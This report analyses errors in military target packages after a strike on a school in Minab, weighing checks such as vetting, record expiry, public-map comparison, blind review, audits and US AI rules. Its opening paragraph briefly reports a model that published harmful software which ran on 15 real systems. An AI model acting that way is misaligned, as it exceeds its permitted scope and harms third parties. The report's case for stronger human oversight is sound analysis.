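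Olympic Destroyer deleted backups along with files. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that it also spread beyond the Games' own network to two hotels, a firm that automates functions at ski resorts, and the IT company Atos in France. Software can also spread this way without anyone intending it. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model published harmful software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that the model had not set out to attack.

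Operations against botnets carry a similar risk, because the hijacked machines belong to innocent people. Steptoe's lawyers note that disabling the malware could also take those machines offline and might leave expensive equipment unusable.

The danger is greatest when a machine does work that can't wait. If the hosting firm had given the gang's old address to a hospital laboratory instead of a physiotherapy clinic, staff might have restored every record by the end of the week, but too late for a patient who needed a blood result on the first day. The ban on Critical Outcomes would probably not have stopped the operation, because nobody expects wiping a gang's server to kill anyone. The memorandum's definition of a cyber effects operation also expressly includes industrial control systems, so the directors could approve an attack on one if they thought death or serious injury was unlikely.

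Owners can also repair a system faster when they know what happened. Without that knowledge, the clinic's staff might spend days looking for a faulty disk or a criminal intruder. The company must report a stray operation to the Center, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the clinic.

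## Which checks could stop a wrong package?

If the company had taken a minute to look for the gang's ransom page again before wiping the server, the clinic would still have its appointments. Checks on military packages usually take longer, and they work best when the person checking has evidence that the package's author didn't use.

### Two checks that miss the same mistake

Suppose a command has 1,000 wrong packages (unrealistically many, to keep the arithmetic simple) and two checks that each miss 20 percent of them. If the checks fail independently, 200 packages get past the first and 40 of those get past the second, or 4 percent of the original 1,000.

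Now suppose half of each check's misses come from one bad record that both checks rely on, such as an old map of a city. Each check still misses 200 packages, but 100 of these are the same for both. Among the other 900 packages, each check misses 100, or one in nine, and about 11 get past both. In total, about 111 wrong packages get through, or 11 percent, nearly three times as many as before.

A third check that relied on the same map would lower the total only to about 101. A third check that didn't use the map would lower it to about 56, even if it missed half of all mistakes. So a mediocre check with separate evidence can be more useful than a good one that relies on the same database. The offices that reviewed the Belgrade target ran several checks, but those checks relied on the same few maps.

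A target package can describe the wrong object, place or owner, or be out of date. The table shows which of these errors each check could catch and what evidence it would add to the package.

| Check | Errors it could catch | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory vetting | All four | Each agency's own intelligence |
| Expiry dates | Out of date | None until someone looks again |
| Linked analysts' notes | Any that an analyst has noticed | Remarks from other systems |
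| Public maps and listings | Wrong object, wrong place, out of date | Sources outside the government |
| Second assessor who hasn't seen the first answer | Wrong object, wrong place, out of date | A fresh reading of the images |
| Civilian harm review | Mostly wrong object and out of date | Who lives, works and studies nearby |
| Random audit | All four, in the packages sampled | Whatever the auditors collect |
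| Minimum wait | Any, with luck | None by itself |

### Vetting and expiry dates

Compulsory vetting would need no new procedure. Commanders would just no longer be allowed to skip the existing one. The main drawback is the time it takes. If 200 of the 1,000 targets for the first day of a war were buildings whose use could have changed, the agencies would need ten sessions at the standard 20 targets per session. Held one after another at the hurried pace of 48 hours each, those sessions would take 20 days. That is too long for a command with a week's notice, unless it had already vetted its list in peacetime.

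The case for vetting relies mostly on the judgement of people who have done it, because nobody has published how many wrong targets it catches. Vetting can also fail without anyone noticing. The DIA runs the target database, MIDB, and is also one of the vetting agencies, so it could be comparing a folder with its own record. If the rule only required commands to send folders out, four abstentions would satisfy it. A better rule would require at least one agency to confirm what the target building is used for, using evidence newer than the record.

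The military's standards already call for taking a target off the list when its intelligence gets too old. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders approved some strikes on Iran despite warnings that the intelligence was out of date. Software could block a target's card from moving to approval until someone entered a newer observation or a named senior officer overrode the block in writing.

Keeping the records up to date might take only a few analysts. In an example with invented numbers, a command that had 5,000 fixed targets and a two-year limit would have to recheck 2,500 a year, or about ten each working day. If each check took two hours, three analysts could do it, though new satellite images would cost extra. By comparison, after the military let its North Korean records go out of date, its emergency effort to refresh them took more than a year for the critical targets alone.

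A target record's expiry date should be set from the last evidence of how people use the site, rather than the last review. Analysts looked at the Minab building several times after 2019, and each review might have renewed the record for another two years without anyone asking what the building was for. A sensible limit for an internet address might be a day.

### What somebody already knew

The analyst who noticed the changes in Minab recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to MIDB. Of the possible changes, that case most clearly supports linking the two systems, because the necessary fact was already in a government computer.

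Linking the systems has proved hard. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede in the April 2026 targeting doctrine, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved, and they urge staff not to rely on local databases. Until the new database is ready, the agencies could perhaps export the remarks weekly and match them to targets by coordinates.

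A link could also give targeteers too many trivial remarks to read. If the shed has thirty remarks attached and most concern a new fence, a busy targeteer may read none. A language model could pick out the few that contradict the record. Someone would still have to act on them, so a contradiction should probably freeze the target until the record's owner replies.

Comparing targets with public maps and business listings would help catch errors that analysts miss. Targeting experts hope an automatic check against sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, according to Bloomberg News. The school in Minab was in Iranian business listings, so such a check would very likely have flagged it. Nobody has published a trial of this check on a full target list.

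The comparison's false alarms would take little time to check. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the comparison flags eight of them along with 5 percent of the rest. Analysts would get about 58 flags, of which only about one in seven would be right. At half an hour each, they could check all 58 in 29 hours, which seems well worth the time to avoid eight strikes on the wrong building.

The comparison would be weakest in places like the edge of a provincial town, where a furniture workshop may have no listing. An enemy who learned of the check could also register a barracks as a kindergarten, so a match should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal. Searching a public website for particular buildings might reveal which ones interest the planners, but downloading the listings for the whole country would avoid that.

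### The tools built since Minab

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The only public result so far is an unnamed person's remark, reported by the Los Angeles Times, that the work has caught "some anomalies". These could be as serious as a school on the target list or as minor as a misspelt place name.

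How many errors the tool could catch depends largely on the information it receives. If it receives only the intelligence already attached to the target, it resembles the third check that relied on the old map. It might still flag a mismatch between a photograph of a football pitch and the label "naval facility". It could catch much more with access to analysts' remarks and public listings, but no public account mentions whether it has that access.

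Before the strike, some Central Command staff reportedly made the mistake of expecting Maven to flag stale information. The tool now gives staff a better reason to expect this, but they may also trust it to catch errors it can't detect. Palantir or the Pentagon could reduce that risk by showing on each card which sources the software searched and which it didn't.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a larger effort based on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a network of agents that would get better information to commanders faster, "while keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The Los Angeles Times presented the effort as similar to the automatic map check. But Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within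 seconds’*, emphasised speed and noted concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

Agents could serve both purposes if some proposed targets and others, using different data, looked for reasons to reject them. If the same agents do both jobs from the same records, commanders may just get wrong targets sooner. There were still no public results by early December.

### People who start without the answer

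A second analyst could try to identify the shed from its coordinates and the latest images, without seeing its label. If the analyst saw timber and thought the building was some kind of joinery, that would obviously conflict with the card. Most analysts shown the 2018 picture of Minab, with its painted walls and play markings, would probably have said it was a school. This check would do little to catch mistakes about ownership, since a trucking firm looks the same from above whoever controls it.

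The evidence for keeping the first reader's answer from the second is indirect. A second reader adds most when the two readers' mistakes are independent, which is much less likely if one has been told the other's answer. No experiment appears to have tested this with working targeteers.

At 20 minutes per target, a second look at 300 targets a day would take 100 hours, or eight to nine people on 12-hour shifts. A command could save time by checking only buildings. Palantir's software already hides parts of the board from some users, so hiding the label shouldn't be difficult. The check is most likely to fail when an analyst answers "can't tell" and a hurried commander treats this as no objection. If the target is a building, somebody ought to respond to that answer by looking for better evidence.

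Civilian harm staff begin by asking who lives, works and studies around the aimpoint. They mostly protect people near a real target, but someone mapping the local schools might discover that the target is itself a school. The officials who investigated Minab weren't sure that such a review would have helped there. It was never compulsory, so Central Command broke no rule by leaving its adviser out.

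The Biden administration built up these teams after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. Restoring them to their former size of about 200 people would mean filling roughly 180 posts.

Official guidance has expanded while staffing has shrunk. The April doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm and advises commands to consider criteria for positively identifying a target. In October, Central Command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some allies, The Straits Times reported. Neither the doctrine nor the symposium adds staff to the process of choosing targets.

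### Counting the mistakes

A random audit covers only a sample of packages, so it would rarely prevent a particular mistaken strike. But it could show which of the other checks work, and it might reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

No armed force has published an error rate for its target packages, though a random audit could estimate one with little work. Suppose independent analysts recheck 300 packages drawn at random from 13,000. If they find no mistakes, the true error rate is very probably below 1 percent. If they find three, it could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 percent. At one working day per package, the audit would take one person a little over a year, or ten people about six weeks.

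The auditors should draw their sample before the strikes, while a wrong target can still come off the list and the building is still there to examine. They would also need evidence from outside MIDB. Otherwise every false record would look correct and the published error rate would be too low.

An audit also needs a rule for what happens when it finds errors. According to the Israeli officers' testimony in the Lavender case, the army found about one name in ten wrong and used the list anyway. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a compulsory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after any case of grave civilian harm. Stopping every strike in the middle of a war would be dangerous, and an enemy might exploit the pause. A pause limited to fixed targets from the same database would be much less risky, and after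 Minab it would have covered the records most likely to contain the same mistake.

Audits also depend on records. Oliverio reported that at the congressional hearing in September, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. If the software doesn't save what it recommended and what the user saw, an auditor can recheck the building but can't find out why the mistake got through.

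### Waiting, and targets that can't wait

A minimum wait before striking fixed targets needs no extra staff. Air planners already work on a 72-hour cycle, although Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see AI as a chance to shorten it. The best evidence for waiting is probably the case of the Chinese ship that American forces almost boarded. The forces took hours to get into position, which gave officials time to reread the intelligence.

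But waiting alone relies on luck, and the false record in Minab went uncorrected for years. A wait is more useful as a deadline for the other checks. If no one could add a building to the list during the last 48 hours, staff would have to finish vetting and comparing it before then. A late demand for a bigger attack, like the one in February, could be met only with targets that had already passed those checks.

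The main objection to these checks is that delay gets people killed. Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, recalls that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, and expects a war against an equal opponent to require hundreds. Some targets must be attacked faster than people can decide to attack them. Enemy artillery, for example, keeps firing while officers fill in forms. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, now advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends, but others without a commercial interest have described the same shortage of targeteers.

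Hart is right about artillery, and few of these checks would suit a gun in the middle of a battle. But he also wants human control to vary with the target, and would keep tight control over some strategic ones. Most first-day targets don't need a decision in seconds. Albergotti describes the Minab compound as a target selected in advance, probably from a list the United States had built over decades. The Pentagon hasn't published a breakdown of the first 1,000 targets in Iran, but a force could hardly strike that many in 24 hours without knowing beforehand where most of them were.

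The shortage of analysts is a more awkward problem. An analyst who spends an hour checking the shed has an hour less to look for a launcher that will fire tomorrow, so even checks on targets that never move could indirectly lead to deaths. This is a good reason to do the slow checks in peacetime and to begin with the automatic ones. It doesn't justify skipping checks, because a missile that hits a furniture workshop can't be used against the launcher either.

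### What the rules require

American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions." That was presumably also true in Minab, where people approved the target.

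The best-known Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). It requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that this doesn't require manual control, so a person can assess the surroundings and release a weapon that then operates on its own. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before development and again before its use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

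The directive barely covers target packages, because a person approves the targets that Maven proposes. People had also chosen the coordinates for the missiles that hit the school. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring proper testing to programs like Maven, but it could also slow corrections. Engineers who now retrain a model overnight might have to wait for senior signatures, so small updates would need a faster route.

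In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of the update. Lawmakers may know more, because the Pentagon has to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

The April 2026 targeting doctrine is in force but unpublished. The Joint Chiefs anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. They also warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't provide. They suggest that AI could corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms, but that would work only if the platforms hadn't all copied the same record.

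Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 puts speed ahead of caution. It includes the phrase "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It offers little support to an officer who wants to hold a target for 48 hours. Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, so the companies can't easily impose their own limits.

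Congress's annual defence authorisation act for 2026, which is law, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so Maven should easily qualify. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no minimum performance. The Pentagon could presumably keep using a system that it had assessed as poor. The act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09.

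The bill for 2027 could do more to check target packages. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate committee's version, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Those two provisions would make audits much easier if they cover decision-support software as well as weapons. The Pentagon office that would do the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

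The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises the House version for not strengthening human control in its statement *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. But one expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that without ways to hold people accountable, even the Senate's text might preserve only the appearance of human control.

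Neither version is law yet. In mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and the bill's future was uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with defence spending. In early December, the Pentagon was still preparing proposals for Congress on a new autonomous warfare command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command as shaky.

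Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons and restrict its use of AI to monitor people in the United States. It would also prohibit autonomous weapon systems from using lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026). That prohibition would not cover a strike on a building that Maven proposed and an officer approved.

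The act has not passed. It made no progress between its introduction on 17 March and early May, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). In June Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected it to become part of the defence bill (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*), but the Senate committee mostly followed a different proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Defense One (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her own bill as amendments.

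None of these measures, as publicly described, would make vetting compulsory or block a target with an expired record. The Pentagon could do both without waiting for Congress. Vetting is optional under a doctrine that the Joint Chiefs last revised in April 2026.
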